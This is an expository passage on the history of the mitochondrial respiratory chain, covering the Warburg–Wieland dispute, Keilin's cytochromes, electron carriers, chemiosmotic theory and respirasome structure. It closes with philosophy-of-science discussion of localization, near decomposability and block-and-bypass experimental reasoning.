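The first of two remaining complications is that component b stays reduced in urethane even when a and c are completely oxidized, according to the summary of Keilin's findings for yeast and muscle in *Cytochrome components in the spadix* (Bendall and Hill, 1955). By the reasoning above, b is still receiving electrons from the food but cannot pass them on. In these cells, then, urethane must block a step between b and the other two cytochromes, rather than the dehydrogenases, as one might think from a and c alone. The position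 of this block puts b nearer the food and gives a first hint of an order among the cytochromes.

Bendall and Hill found a different pattern in mitochondria from the flower spike of an arum. When they added urethane and succinate, the reduction of all the bands after shaking was only delayed, and a and c reappeared before the band at 560 nanometres, which lies near b's. With cyanide, a and c stayed reduced in air, as they do in yeast, but the 560 band became much weaker. Some electrons in this plant evidently reach oxygen by a route that avoids the cyanide block, as in the algae that had puzzled Warburg.

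The second complication is that the effects of the two poisons don't prove that electrons pass through cytochrome on their way to oxygen. If cytochrome sat on a side branch, exchanging electrons with an unknown carrier on the main route but passing none to oxygen, it would still become reduced when cyanide blocked the main route and oxidized when urethane did. The poisons show only that cytochrome is in contact with the chain between the two blocks. Settling the question required an experiment in which the amount of cytochrome affected the rate of respiration, and Keilin had one by 1930.

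### The oxidase that acts on cytochrome

If cyanide stops something beyond cytochrome, a catalyst must normally transfer electrons from cytochrome to oxygen. Keilin looked for it among known enzymes and settled on indophenol oxidase. In 1885 Paul Ehrlich had injected animals with a mixture of two nearly colourless chemicals, a naphthol and an amine related to paraphenylenediamine. Many of their tissues turned blue because they had oxidized the mixture to the dye indophenol. Later workers credited the reaction to an enzyme and named it after the dye. Nobody knew what the enzyme did in the cell, which contains neither of Ehrlich's chemicals.

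Keilin noticed that the same substances inhibited this enzyme and the missing catalyst. Cyanide and hydrogen sulphide prevented the blue colour and kept cytochrome reduced in air. Urethane had little effect on the blue colour and did not prevent yeast from oxidizing its cytochrome. In 1927 he found that carbon monoxide inhibits the indophenol oxidase of yeast and that light relieves the inhibition. Warburg had just used the same test on respiration itself, and Keilin's result was strong evidence that indophenol oxidase, or something very like it, works at the oxygen end.

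He set out the whole scheme in *Cytochrome and respiratory enzymes* (1929). Peter Mitchell, who won a Nobel Prize for explaining how cells store the energy of respiration, named his lecture after the idea. In *David Keilin's Respiratory Chain Concept and Its Chemiosmotic Consequences* (1978) he traced the concept of the respiratory chain to this paper. Keilin restated it at the start of a paper the next year, *Cytochrome and intracellular oxidase*, where he called cytochrome "a carrier between two kinds of respiratory enzymes". He listed five parts: the dehydrogenases, the food molecules they act on, the three cytochromes together with some haem not bound to them, the indophenol oxidase, and oxygen. Arranged in the order in which the electrons travel, and leaving out the loose haem, this gives

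food molecule → dehydrogenase → cytochromes a, b and c → oxidase → oxygen

Wieland's enzymes are on the left and Warburg's kind of enzyme is on the right. Keilin described this as one type of respiratory mechanism and did not claim that all cells use it. Lactic acid bacteria had supplied Wieland's laboratory with its best evidence for peroxide, and most of them have no working cytochromes.

The proposed sequence was still largely inferred from experiments with poisons. Keilin tried to test its last part by isolating the oxidase and the cytochromes and seeing whether together they did what neither could do alone. He failed because every active oxidase preparation contained some cytochrome, and he could not extract all three cytochromes from any cell. Instead, he measured the activity of a heart muscle preparation that had lost part of its cytochrome, then measured it again after adding cytochrome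 c from yeast.

The added cytochrome greatly increased the rate at which the preparation oxidized paraphenylenediamine. It had the same effect with hydroquinone, cysteine and ascorbic acid, as Keilin and Hartree (1939) recall in *Cytochrome and cytochrome oxidase*. A pigment on a side branch would have made no lasting difference to the rate. Cytochrome c must therefore carry the electrons, at least on the stretch of the chain that these substances use:

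paraphenylenediamine → cytochrome c → oxidase → oxygen

This also explained Ehrlich's blue tissues. His chemicals reduce cytochrome c, which the oxidase then oxidizes; they do not react with the oxidase directly. The scheme also accounts for Szent-Györgyi's results with paraphenylenediamine, because the compound's electrons enter the chain after the dehydrogenases but before the point that cyanide blocks. Keilin and his colleague Edward Hartree later renamed the enzyme cytochrome oxidase, because the only direct action anyone had found for it was oxidizing reduced cytochrome.

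Paraphenylenediamine gives up electrons easily, so the experiment does not show how a dehydrogenase at the other end of the chain passes hydrogen from succinic acid to the cytochromes, or whether another carrier lies between them.

The larger gap was in explaining the reaction with oxygen. When Keilin reduced purified cytochrome c and shook it with air, its absorption bands remained, although the same pigment lost them within moments in a living yeast cell. Haem iron can therefore exchange electrons readily yet barely react with oxygen. In cytochrome c, the protein wraps around the haem and occupies both positions on the iron where a gas could attach, whereas haemoglobin leaves one free.

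The chain depended on an oxidase that Keilin knew only by its effects. He could not purify it or confidently assign any of the four bands to it. Warburg's spectrum of the *Atmungsferment* could not be compared band for band with Keilin's, because Warburg had measured the enzyme bound to carbon monoxide, while Keilin had observed pigments without carbon monoxide. Nobody had yet found a band that belonged to the oxidase in both men's measurements. Warburg also doubted that the cytochromes were a necessary part of respiration.

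## From cytochromes to the respiratory chain

### What the two sides conceded

Warburg explained his doubts about the cytochromes in his Nobel lecture of December 1931. He accepted that living cells contain the three pigments MacMunn and Keilin had seen, and that these take up electrons when the cell runs out of oxygen. He said his enzyme might oxidize food indirectly, through the cytochromes, so that respiration consists of four iron reactions instead of one. But the cytochromes might also take up electrons only when a cell holds more activated food than usual. Yeast without oxygen is probably in that condition, because it keeps activating food that it cannot burn. Keilin's most striking observation, that the cytochromes in such yeast take up electrons, therefore could not rule out Warburg's alternative.

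He was more definite about the cell's fuel. He granted that its activation comes first, "as postulated" by Wieland and Thunberg, because nobody had managed to make the fuel reduce iron in a test tube without adding an enzyme of unknown composition.

Wieland conceded less in print. His Silliman lectures of 1932 restated his theory, and the main concession on his side was still the finding by Bertho and others that dehydrogenases are selective in the acceptors they use.

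Each school had also assumed that once its own enzyme had acted, the food and the oxygen could react directly and release all the energy in one burst. *A Symposium on Respiratory Enzymes* (Meyerhof, Ball and colleagues, 1942), a volume of lectures from a 1941 meeting in Wisconsin, describes this assumption. During the 1930s biochemists found more and more carriers between the food and the oxygen, and a direct reaction came to look doubtful.

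### Hydrogen carriers made from vitamins

Several of these carriers came from Warburg's own laboratory. After seeing methylene blue make red blood cells respire, he and Walter Christian made an extract of horse red cells and added a sugar phosphate as fuel. They separated three components that the reaction needed: a dehydrogenase specific to the sugar phosphate, a small molecule called a pyridine nucleotide, and a yellow protein.

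Cells have two such nucleotides, now called NAD and NADP, which differ by one phosphate group. The red cell extract used NADP, but most of the dehydrogenases that supply respiration use NAD. The working part of both is nicotinamide, a form of the vitamin niacin. With RH₂ again standing for the substrate, the reaction is

RH₂ + NAD⁺ → R + NADH + H⁺

The nucleotide takes two electrons and one hydrogen nucleus, and the other nucleus goes into the surrounding water. Each substrate needs its own dehydrogenase, but different dehydrogenases can use the same carrier. NADH binds them only loosely, so it can drift away and deliver its electrons elsewhere. It hardly reacts with oxygen by itself, which explains why lactic acid, whose dehydrogenase in muscle uses NAD, gave no hydrogen to oxygen in Szent-Györgyi's experiments.

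The yellow protein was the first known flavoprotein. Its colour comes from riboflavin phosphate, a derivative of vitamin B2. The Swedish biochemist Hugo Theorell separated the coloured group from the protein by dialysing the enzyme against dilute acid for 72 hours, which let the small coloured molecule pass out through a membrane. When he recombined the two, the enzyme worked again.

Flavins can also take or give electrons one at a time. Richard Kuhn and Theodor Wagner-Jauregg saw a red intermediate when they reduced riboflavin in acid, and Erwin Haas later found it in the yellow enzyme. The intermediate is a flavin that carries one electron instead of two. NADH gives up its electrons in pairs, but the iron of a cytochrome can take only one. A flavin can accept a pair from NADH and pass the electrons on one at a time.

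Warburg had now found two iron-free carriers in the part of respiration that Wieland's theory was about. He and Keilin still disagreed about which pigment was the oxidase at the other end of the chain.

### Cytochrome a₃

Warburg and Negelein thought they had seen the oxidase directly in vinegar bacteria, as a weak band at 589 nanometres that carbon monoxide moved to 592. Keilin thought instead that the band came from a breakdown product of cytochrome a and occurred only in certain bacteria.

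Keilin and Hartree found a better candidate in heart muscle in 1938 and described it in full the next year. Keilin had attributed the orange band at 600 to 605 nanometres to cytochrome a alone. When they added carbon monoxide to a reduced extract, part of the band stayed in place and a new band appeared at 590 nanometres. They then cleared the cloudy extract with strong sugar solution, glycerine or bile salts, which let them examine the much stronger bands in the blue. There, carbon monoxide moved part of the band at 448 nanometres to 432. They concluded that the orange band belonged to two pigments, only one of which binds carbon monoxide, and they named that one cytochrome a₃.

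Researchers could compare the new bands with the spectrum Warburg had calculated from the effect of light on poisoned cells. In 1941 Joseph Melnick applied Warburg's method to a heart muscle extract, with succinate as the fuel.

| Measurement of the carbon monoxide compound | Yellow band (nanometres) | Blue band (nanometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Warburg, effect of light on living cells | 592 | 432 |
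| Keilin and Hartree, seen directly in heart extract | 590 | 432 |
| Melnick, effect of light on heart extract | 589 | 450 |

Cytochrome a₃ also behaved as an oxidase should. Oxygen oxidized it, and once cyanide combined with it, oxygen could no longer oxidize the other cytochromes.

Keilin and Hartree listed three objections to their own conclusion. They could not show that reduced cytochrome c passes electrons to a₃, though they considered the experiments technically unsatisfactory. Light did not seem to split the compound of a₃ with carbon monoxide when oxygen was absent. And with carbon monoxide present, air could still oxidize cytochromes a, b and c while the spectrum of that compound remained visible. If carbon monoxide had blocked a₃, and a₃ was the only route to oxygen, the other three should have stayed reduced.

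They suggested a simple answer to the second objection themselves. Light may free the iron, but if there is no oxygen to react with the iron, carbon monoxide can bind to it again at once. The third objection is harder to answer. A small amount of a₃ without carbon monoxide might be enough to oxidize the others, if they can all reach it. The physiologist Roughton (1939), in *Referee's report by Francis John Worsley Roughton*, recommended the paper to the Royal Society, calling its arguments "bold and ingenious" though open to objection.

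Melnick's blue band differed from the other two measurements by 18 nanometres, and Elmer Stotz of Harvard told the Wisconsin meeting that the matter was still unclear. In the 1950s Britton Chance built spectrophotometers that could measure small colour changes in cloudy samples, and he and L. N. Castor repeated the light experiments on yeast and other cells. They resolved the discrepancy by finding bands near 590 and 430 nanometres, as Warburg had, which matched those of the a₃ compound.

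Cytochromes a and a₃ turned out to be two chemically identical haems in one large protein. They behave differently because the protein leaves room for a gas to bind to the iron of a₃ but not to that of a. Warburg's *Atmungsferment*, Keilin's oxidase and the protein that contains a₃ are the same enzyme.

### Rebuilding the path from its parts

Warburg doubted whether the cytochromes lie on the normal path of respiration, and measuring how fast they react could test this. An oxygen molecule needs four electrons to become water, and cytochrome c carries one at a time. Yeast that takes up 40 microlitres of oxygen per milligram per hour must therefore pass about 2 nanomoles of electrons per milligram per second. If each milligram contains a quarter of a nanomole of cytochrome c, each molecule has to take up and give up an electron about eight times a second. Haas found that cytochrome c in living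 yeast does this fast enough to account for all the oxygen the cells use. After that it was hard to maintain that the pigment takes up electrons only in unusual conditions.

There was still a gap in the middle of the chain. Warburg's yellow enzyme passed electrons to cytochrome c extremely slowly. In 1940 Haas, Bernard Horecker and Thorfin Hogness in Chicago isolated another flavoprotein from yeast that reacted with cytochrome c more than 100,000 times as fast, and they named it cytochrome c reductase. They could then assemble a path from separate components:

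sugar phosphate → dehydrogenase → NADP → cytochrome c reductase → cytochrome c

Hogness demonstrated the reduction of cytochrome c to the Wisconsin audience. He shone a lamp through a glass cell containing every component of the reaction except the reductase and projected the spectrum on the wall. No bands appeared until he added the reductase, and then two broad black bands slowly formed as cytochrome c took up electrons. Adding hydrogen peroxide had no effect, but the bands vanished when he then added an enzyme that uses peroxide to oxidize cytochrome c.

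Meyerhof and colleagues showed that separate proteins can pass electrons along in a fixed order. They did not show that cells burn food by this route, and biochemists no longer place the NADP enzyme on the main path of respiration. NADPH, the reduced form of NADP, mostly supplies electrons for building molecules.

It took longer to find what links the flavins to the cytochromes on the main path. In 1941 Ball could not say whether cytochrome b was the link. By 1957 there were several candidates. Leuthardt's *Die Atmungskette*, a survey of the chain for Swiss chemists published that year, included Carl Martius's proposal that vitamin K carries hydrogen from NADH to cytochrome b, and perhaps vitamin E somewhere after it. It also included an unidentified "Slater factor" before cytochrome c. Certain sulphur compounds destroyed this factor if oxygen was present.

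The carrier in the position Martius had proposed for vitamin K turned out to be a related molecule, ubiquinone, which Frederick Crane and his colleagues isolated from beef heart in 1957. It is small and fat-soluble enough to move within a membrane. The Slater factor was later identified as a protein whose iron is bound to sulphur rather than haem.

By 1962 Youssef Hatefi and his colleagues had separated the chain of beef heart mitochondria into four large protein assemblies, called complexes I to IV, and put them back together. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Amazing structure of respirasome*, list the evidence that fixed the order of the carriers: their redox potentials, how oxidized each was when the system reached a balance, and the effects of poisons that blocked particular carriers. Reassembling the chain was a further test, which Keilin had tried and failed to carry out.

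### The chain and its energy

In mammals, most electrons enter the respiratory chain from NADH:

NADH → complex I → ubiquinone → complex III → cytochrome c → complex IV → oxygen

Complex II, a second entry point for electrons into the chain, contains the succinate enzyme that Thunberg studied. It passes electrons from succinic acid through a flavin and iron–sulphur groups to ubiquinone.

The redox potential of a carrier expresses, in volts, how strongly it attracts electrons. Electrons tend to move from carriers with a lower potential to those with a higher one. To measure the potential of cytochrome c, Stotz and his colleagues mixed it with a dye of known potential and let the two exchange electrons. They used the colours to determine how much of each was reduced, and calculated a potential of +0.262 volts. A French group had obtained +0.254 volts by putting an electrode in mixtures of the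 oxidized and reduced pigment. The values below are rounded modern standard values at neutral pH. Those for carriers inside the complexes vary somewhat with the species and the method.

| Component | What holds the electrons | Potential (volts) |
|---|---|---|
| NADH | nicotinamide | −0.32 |
| Complex I | flavin, then iron–sulphur groups | about −0.30 at the flavin |
| Ubiquinone | a ring that takes up two hydrogens | +0.05 |
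| Complex III | cytochrome b, an iron–sulphur group, cytochrome c₁ | about +0.08 at b, +0.22 at c₁ |
| Cytochrome c | haem iron | +0.25 |
| Complex IV (cytochrome oxidase) | copper, haem a, then haem a₃ with copper | about +0.29 at a, +0.35 at a₃ |
| Oxygen | becomes water | +0.82 |

The energy released is the number of electrons, *n*, times the voltage between the two ends, times Faraday's constant, *F*, which is the charge on a mole of electrons:

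ΔG = −*n* · *F* · ΔE

ΔE = 0.816 − (−0.320) ≈ 1.14 volts

ΔG = −2 × 96.5 × 1.14 ≈ −220 kilojoules per mole of NADH

The minus sign means the reaction releases energy. The step from NADH to ubiquinone releases about 70 kilojoules, the step from ubiquinone to cytochrome c about 40, and the last step, to oxygen, about 110. Ball compared the chain to the locks of a canal, in which a boat changes level a little at a time.

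The respiratory chain releases most of the energy in food. Each molecule of glucose, together with water, supplies 24 hydrogens, or twelve pairs. Ten pairs enter the chain through NADH and two from succinic acid, whose oxidation releases about 150 kilojoules per mole of pairs. The twelve pairs together release about 2,500 of the roughly 2,800 kilojoules available from a mole of glucose.

The potentials show which way electrons can flow, but not the path they take. NADH would release just as much energy by reducing oxygen directly, but that reaction is too slow to matter. When two carriers have similar potentials, as cytochromes c and a do, their order cannot be determined from the potentials alone. A carrier may also have other roles. In rat liver, Ball found about 340 molecules of NAD for each molecule of cytochrome c, many more than would be expected if NAD only passed electrons along the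 chain. One reason is that NAD also takes part in reactions that use no oxygen.

### Exceptions to both theories

In nearly all animal respiration, oxygen reacts with a haem iron enzyme that cyanide and carbon monoxide block, as Warburg claimed. The enzyme also needs copper, as nutritional experiments had suggested by 1941. M. O. Schultze found that rats made anaemic by a lack of copper lost cytochrome oxidase, and that their bone marrow quickly recovered it when they received copper. Stotz pointed out that this did not prove that the enzyme contains copper, because rats also need copper to regenerate haemoglobin, which contains none.

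Crystal structures from 1995 onwards confirmed that copper is part of cytochrome oxidase. Two copper atoms accept electrons from cytochrome c and pass them to haem a. A third copper sits opposite the iron of haem a₃, and oxygen binds between them. Warburg's light method could not have revealed this third copper, because the copper absorbs almost no visible light. The spectrum he obtained was that of the haem beside it.

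Wieland's claim that enzymes remove hydrogen from food also stands, and most of these enzymes pass it to NAD. His equation for peroxide holds for a smaller group. Krebs found an enzyme in kidney that oxidizes D-amino acids, the mirror images of the usual building blocks of protein, and that cyanide does not inhibit. In 1938 Warburg and Christian purified it and found that it contains a flavin. The reduced flavin reacts directly with oxygen:

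amino acid + H₂O + O₂ → keto acid + NH₃ + H₂O₂

Warburg's laboratory had therefore purified an enzyme that uses oxygen in the way Wieland had described. The milk enzyme that Wieland studied in 1914 is also a flavoprotein. Ball thought such enzymes contribute little to the cell's energy, because cyanide stops most of the cell's oxygen uptake without stopping them. He compared them to incinerators that dispose of unwanted substances.

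Many plants can pass electrons to oxygen by a route that fits neither theory well. Bendall and Hill had seen signs of it in arum mitochondria poisoned with cyanide. Biochemists later found the enzyme responsible, the alternative oxidase. It takes electrons from ubiquinone and passes them to oxygen, making water and bypassing cytochrome c and cytochrome oxidase. It contains iron, as Warburg would have expected, but the iron is not in a haem, and cyanide does not block the enzyme.

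Electrons on this route release about 150 kilojoules per mole of electron pairs between ubiquinone and oxygen, all of it as heat. The arum uses the heat to warm its flower spike, which helps spread the scent that attracts insects. The plant consumes a great deal of oxygen but captures very little of the energy, so oxygen uptake alone cannot show how much useful energy a cell obtains.

### How the cell captures the energy

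Sea-urchin eggs had already provided a hint of this. Cyanide stops a fertilized egg's respiration and its normal activity. The physiologist Irvin Korr pointed out that methylene blue restores the oxygen uptake but not the activity. The dye carries electrons around the poisoned oxidase, as it did in the muscle experiments of 1924. If respiration were only the passage of electrons to oxygen, the egg should have recovered.

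Biochemists had not yet linked the chain to ATP, the molecule that cells use to transfer energy. In the late 1930s Herman Kalckar and Vladimir Belitser found that respiring tissue attaches phosphate to other molecules, and Belitser estimated that it attaches two or more phosphates for each atom of oxygen it consumes. Much of this phosphate goes into making ATP from ADP, which has one phosphate fewer. In 1951 Albert Lehninger showed that the oxidation of NADH through the chain drives this process.

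Biochemists at first looked for a chemical intermediate. In the breakdown of sugar without oxygen, an enzyme oxidizes its substrate and attaches phosphate to it, and the product then passes the phosphate to ADP. E. C. Slater proposed in 1953 that the respiratory chain works similarly. Many laboratories searched for the energy-rich compound his proposal required. According to Mitchell, by 1965 the field was "littered with the smouldering conceptual remains" of failed candidates.

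Mitchell had proposed in 1961 that there was no such compound. In his theory the chain uses the energy of the electrons to move protons, which are hydrogen nuclei, across a membrane. This creates a difference in voltage and acidity between the two sides, and the protons flow back through a separate enzyme that makes ATP. The theory made four assumptions that could be tested separately:

1. The enzyme that makes ATP spans the membrane, and protons passing through it drive the reaction. It can also run backwards.
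2. The respiratory chain spans the same membrane and moves protons across it as electrons pass.
3. Other proteins in the membrane exchange protons for dissolved substances, which lets fuel and phosphate through and keeps the compartment from swelling.
4. The membrane itself is closed and lets very few protons leak through.

In mitochondria the chain moves protons out of the inner compartment. The resulting force, in millivolts, is

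Δp = Δψ + 60 · ΔpH

Δψ is the voltage across the membrane, and ΔpH is how much more alkaline the inside is than the outside. With a voltage of 150 millivolts and a pH difference of 0.7, Δp is about 190 millivolts, or roughly 18 kilojoules per mole of protons. The two electrons of NADH move about ten protons, which would store about 180 of the 220 kilojoules.

The theory explained why dinitrophenol, a weak acid, stops ATP production but not respiration. Dinitrophenol carries protons back through the membrane, so the force collapses while the electrons keep moving. In 1966 André Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe tested the first assumption in chloroplasts, the structures in which plants carry out photosynthesis. They soaked chloroplast membranes in acid and then moved them to an alkaline solution in the dark. The proton difference alone was enough for the membranes to make ATP, with no light driving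 electrons through them.

Mitchell had to correct some details, including the direction in which he first thought the protons moved. His four assumptions held up, and they explain the results with sea-urchin eggs. Methylene blue takes electrons to oxygen without passing them through complexes III and IV, so the egg uses oxygen but moves too few protons. The assumptions also explain why the whole process needs an intact membrane, even though single steps work in solution. Warburg had remarked in 1931 that respiration requires the living cell as well as his enzyme and fuel.

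Mitchell's theory required the complexes to lie in the same membrane, but they did not have to be next to one another. For years most biochemists pictured them drifting separately, with ubiquinone and cytochrome c moving between them. In 2000 Hermann Schägger and Kathy Pfeiffer treated beef heart mitochondria with a mild detergent and found complexes I, III and IV joined in larger groups, now called respirasomes. But a detergent can rearrange the proteins it extracts, so it was uncertain what the groups looked like in a cell.

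Waltz, Righetto and colleagues (2025), in *In-cell architecture of the mitochondrial respiratory chain*, examined the chain inside frozen cells of the green alga *Chlamydomonas*. They cut the cells into slices 100 to 200 nanometres thick with an ion beam, photographed each slice from many angles with an electron microscope, and computed three-dimensional images. The enzymes that make ATP sat along the sharply curved edges of the membrane folds, and the respiratory complexes sat on the flat parts. The researchers found one main type of respirasome, made of two copies of complex I, four of complex III and six of complex IV. Averaging 14,494 copies of it gave a structure detailed enough to show the haems. When they extracted the respirasome with detergent, they recovered about half of it, with one complex IV missing.

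They also saw cytochrome c attached to complexes III and IV. Its binding sites on the two complexes are 9 to 25 nanometres apart within one respirasome. The facing membrane, which has its own respirasomes, is only about 15 nanometres away. Cytochrome c could therefore carry an electron from complex III in one respirasome to complex IV in another, where the electron would reach oxygen. The researchers still plan to investigate why the complexes are joined at all, according to the University of Basel's *The cell's powerhouses*.

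## When two rival localizations can both be partly right

The finished respiratory chain includes both Warburg's enzyme and Wieland's, although each man had thought his own sufficient. Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* gives an account of how a dispute can end this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* credits the book with basing a model of scientific discovery on the idea of mechanism. The book's chapter on direct localization covers phrenology, which assigned mental faculties to regions of the brain and judged their size from the skull, and then respiration, in a section headed "Competing Models of Cellular Respiration".

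On this reading, Warburg and Wieland both made the simplifying assumption that one kind of enzyme does the essential work, and each chose a real enzyme. Biochemists could not reconcile the two men's evidence until they divided respiration into steps, which turned two direct localizations into a complex one.

Phrenology fared worse because, although the brain does have specialized regions, phrenologists assigned them faculties such as benevolence that match nothing any region does. Bechtel and Richardson call this kind of error false localization, in which the system has distinct components but the investigator has divided its work wrongly or chosen the wrong level of analysis. Warburg and Wieland had each only overstated the role of a real component, so later biochemists could keep both enzymes and assign each a smaller role.

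A direct localization can also fail without a rival. Eduard Buchner, who had fermented sugar without living cells, attributed the whole process to a single enzyme, "zymase". As Bechtel recounts in *Building Interlevel Theories*, fermentation in yeast juice slowed sharply after a few minutes, and in 1906 Arthur Harden and William Young found that the juice also needed a small, heat-resistant substance, which they called a coenzyme.

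### Coenzymes and near decomposability

Coenzymes also complicate the picture of respiration as a row of carriers, because they make the two ends of the chain depend on each other. A cell has little NAD. A gram of liver contains slightly less than a micromole, and roughly three micromoles of hydrogen pairs pass through that NAD each minute. If nothing removed the hydrogen, all of the NAD would be carrying it in about 15 seconds. When cyanide stops the oxidase in a living cell, the dehydrogenases that depend on NAD therefore soon stop too, although cyanide does not act on them directly.

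In fermenting yeast, early and late steps depend on each other. An early step passes hydrogen to NAD, and the last step, which makes alcohol, removes it from NAD. Bechtel points out in *Biological Mechanisms* that biochemists usually draw fermentation as a straight line from glucose to alcohol, with the NAD reactions off to one side. Those reactions form a cycle that links distant steps. Bechtel thinks people tend to picture a straight line because they naturally imagine each part of a mechanism handing its product to the next.

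The picture can lead to wrong experimental conclusions. Fermentation researchers had a rule that an intermediate must ferment at least as fast as sugar. Harden and Young used this rule to exclude a sugar carrying two phosphate groups, which fermented very slowly in their juice. That sugar is an intermediate. It fermented slowly because making the juice had destroyed enzymes that the pathway needs to keep its phosphate circulating, not because of its place in the sequence.

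If every part of a cell depends on the others, it may seem hopeless to assign functions to parts at all. Herbert Simon, who worked on economics, psychology and computing, described a middle case that he called near decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable if it meets two conditions:

1. Over short periods, each component behaves almost independently of what the other components are doing.
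2. Over long periods, each component depends on the others only in an aggregate way, through their combined effect and not through the details of their behaviour.

Cytochrome oxidase fits this description fairly well. Once it holds enough electrons, it turns an oxygen molecule into water in about a millisecond, whatever is happening elsewhere. Over minutes it depends on the rest of the chain, but only for its supply of reduced cytochrome c. Whether the electrons came from sugar or fat makes no difference.

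The discovery that respiratory complexes are joined in larger groups raised doubt about whether the respiratory chain is nearly decomposable. If ubiquinone were trapped inside a group and passed straight from complex I to complex III, the group would work as one unit. Fedor and Hirst (2018), in *Mitochondrial Supercomplexes Do Not Enhance Catalysis by Quinone Channeling*, tested this idea by adding an alternative oxidase to mammalian heart membranes, which normally have none. The enzyme could take electrons only from ubiquinone it could reach, yet it substantially raised the rate at which the membranes oxidized NADH. Ubiquinone reduced by complex I must therefore be available outside the group, as near decomposability requires.

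Biochemists can trace the electrons' route by studying the chain's components separately, but the speed of respiration depends on the whole system, including the cell's demand for ATP. Mitochondria supplied with ADP, from which they make ATP, respire several times faster than mitochondria without it. When the cell uses little ATP, the proton force across the membrane builds up and slows electrons all along the chain.

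Philosophers disagree about how common nearly decomposable systems are. Simon expected many of them, because evolution should build complex things faster from stable subassemblies. Similarly, a watchmaker who assembles ten parts at a time loses less work when interrupted. Richard Levins and William Wimsatt replied that parts that evolve together long enough specialize and lose their independence. Mitochondria, for example, descend from free-living bacteria and can no longer live outside the cell.

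*Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences* goes further and argues that most complex biological systems violate both assumptions, because context and system-wide constraints shape what the parts do. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis from the London School of Economics, examines Bechtel and Richardson's own doubt that biochemical pathways are modular enough to explain part by part. The Warburg–Wieland dispute was about which enzyme carries out which reaction, and these criticisms bear more on how a pathway behaves over time.

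### Whether the chain replaced both theories

A less generous reading of the history is that both theories were wrong and a third replaced them. One argument for this reading is that the simplest combination of the two, the 1924 scheme in which activated oxygen oxidizes activated hydrogen, was false, because the two never react directly. Keilin, who belonged to neither school, found the cytochromes that carry electrons between them.

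Adding Keilin's cytochromes was not enough either. Of the eleven hydrogen donors that Ogston and Green compared, only succinic acid reduced cytochrome. The other ten must need another carrier, which Szent-Györgyi called "the missing link", and neither Warburg's theory nor Wieland's had allowed for one.

Biochemists' understanding of the process Warburg and Wieland were explaining also changed. Early research treated metabolism as a source of heat. Bechtel points out that biochemists saw only after Karl Lohmann discovered ATP in 1929 that the main product of metabolism is a substance that supplies energy to the rest of the cell. Warburg and Wieland had been explaining how food gets oxidized, which was only part of the problem.

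A direct localization claims that a certain component exists, that the function needs it, and that no other component matters. Warburg's first two claims are compatible with Wieland's first two, and all four survived. Their third claims contradict each other, and both were false.

The respiratory chain includes both Warburg's and Wieland's enzymes, and each does much the same job there that its discoverer had demonstrated. Usually less of a replaced theory survives, as with Schönbein's ozone, which has no place in the chain.

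The new work was also too closely connected to Warburg's and Wieland's to be a simple replacement for it. Mitchell credited the concept of the chain to Keilin and to work on hydrogen carriers by Warburg, Wieland and others. Keilin built his 1929 scheme around an oxidase and dehydrogenases, and Warburg's laboratory helped identify the working part of NAD, the carrier that best fits Szent-Györgyi's missing link.

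Before Keilin published anything on cytochrome, Fleisch and Szent-Györgyi had also concluded that respiration needs both enzymes. Their conclusion was therefore a prediction, and it held up when researchers discovered the middle of the chain. Bechtel and Richardson's reading is right about the components, but the two theories together still did not explain respiration, as the replacement reading holds.

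### What blocking and bypassing can distinguish

The reasoning that joined the two theories does not depend on chemistry. Suppose that a cell normally moves 100 units of hydrogen an hour from food to oxygen, and that researchers have found two enzymes, A and B, that might be involved. Consider three arrangements:

- B alone does everything, and A has nothing to do with the process.
- The enzymes work in series. A takes hydrogen from food, and B passes it to oxygen.
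- The enzymes work in parallel. Each is a complete route from food to oxygen, with A carrying 60 units and B carrying 40, and neither can carry more.

A substitute for B, such as a dye, picks up hydrogen that A has loosened and delivers it to oxygen, but cannot itself take hydrogen from food. A substitute for A supplies B directly with what A would have given it. This example assumes that in the series arrangement either substitute works at 80 per cent of the normal rate.

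| Intervention | B alone | A and B in series | A and B in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Block A | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Block B | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Block both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block A, add a substitute for A | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Block B, add a substitute for B | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| Block both, add a substitute for B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who favors B will start by blocking B. The flow drops to zero whether B is the sole cause or one link in a series, so the researcher cannot distinguish these possibilities by repeating the experiment more carefully or in more kinds of cells.

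Blocking A should distinguish the two arrangements, since the flow stays at 100 in one and drops to zero in the other. But this works only if the poison for A doesn't also affect B. A defender of B can always suggest that it does, as Wieland did from the other side when he argued that cyanide harms the dehydrogenases through peroxide.

Bypassing B avoids this difficulty. If B is the sole cause, the substitute has nothing to pick up and the flow stays at zero. If A and B act in series, the flow returns to 80, which shows that A was still working and that the block affected only the steps after A. The bottom row of the table is the control, because if the flow returned even with A blocked, the substitute would be producing it alone. In the muscle experiments, methylene blue was the substitute for B, and malonic acid, which blocks the succinate enzyme, provided the control.

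The table assumes that every block is complete and that no enzyme has capacity to spare. Let *a* and *b* be the most hydrogen that A and B can carry, and *d* the most that the cell can use or supply. Then

series: flow = the smallest of *a*, *b* and *d*

parallel: flow = the smaller of *a* + *b* and *d*

In a series where *a* and *d* are 100 and *b* is 300, poisoning half of B changes nothing, because the remaining 150 still exceeds 100, but poisoning nine-tenths of it cuts the flow to 30. In a parallel arrangement where each enzyme could carry all 100 units, blocking either one alone has no effect, but blocking both stops the flow. Someone who tried the two poisons separately would conclude that neither enzyme matters. Some plant mitochondria behave much like this. Cyanide alone leaves much of their respiration intact, as does salicylhydroxamic acid, which blocks the alternative oxidase,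 but the two together nearly abolish it.

A bypass can also mislead if the system contains a cycle. Szent-Györgyi suspected that succinic and fumaric acid were the missing link. In his theory, hydrogen from food turned fumaric acid into succinic acid, and the succinate enzyme passed the hydrogen on to cytochrome. His evidence was good. The respiration of minced pigeon muscle fades quickly in a flask, but a little fumaric acid kept it going. He could recover the acid unchanged afterwards, so it was not serving as fuel. Malonic acid stopped respiration, as expected if all the hydrogen passed through the succinate enzyme.

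He then added malonic acid and fumaric acid together, and respiration continued. This seemed to refute the theory, since fumaric acid was working even though the enzyme it supposedly depended on was blocked. He proposed instead that malic and oxaloacetic acid carried the hydrogen. His colleague N. B. Das later argued that the experiment did not rule out the original theory, because fumaric acid might stay bound to the enzyme better than succinic acid does.

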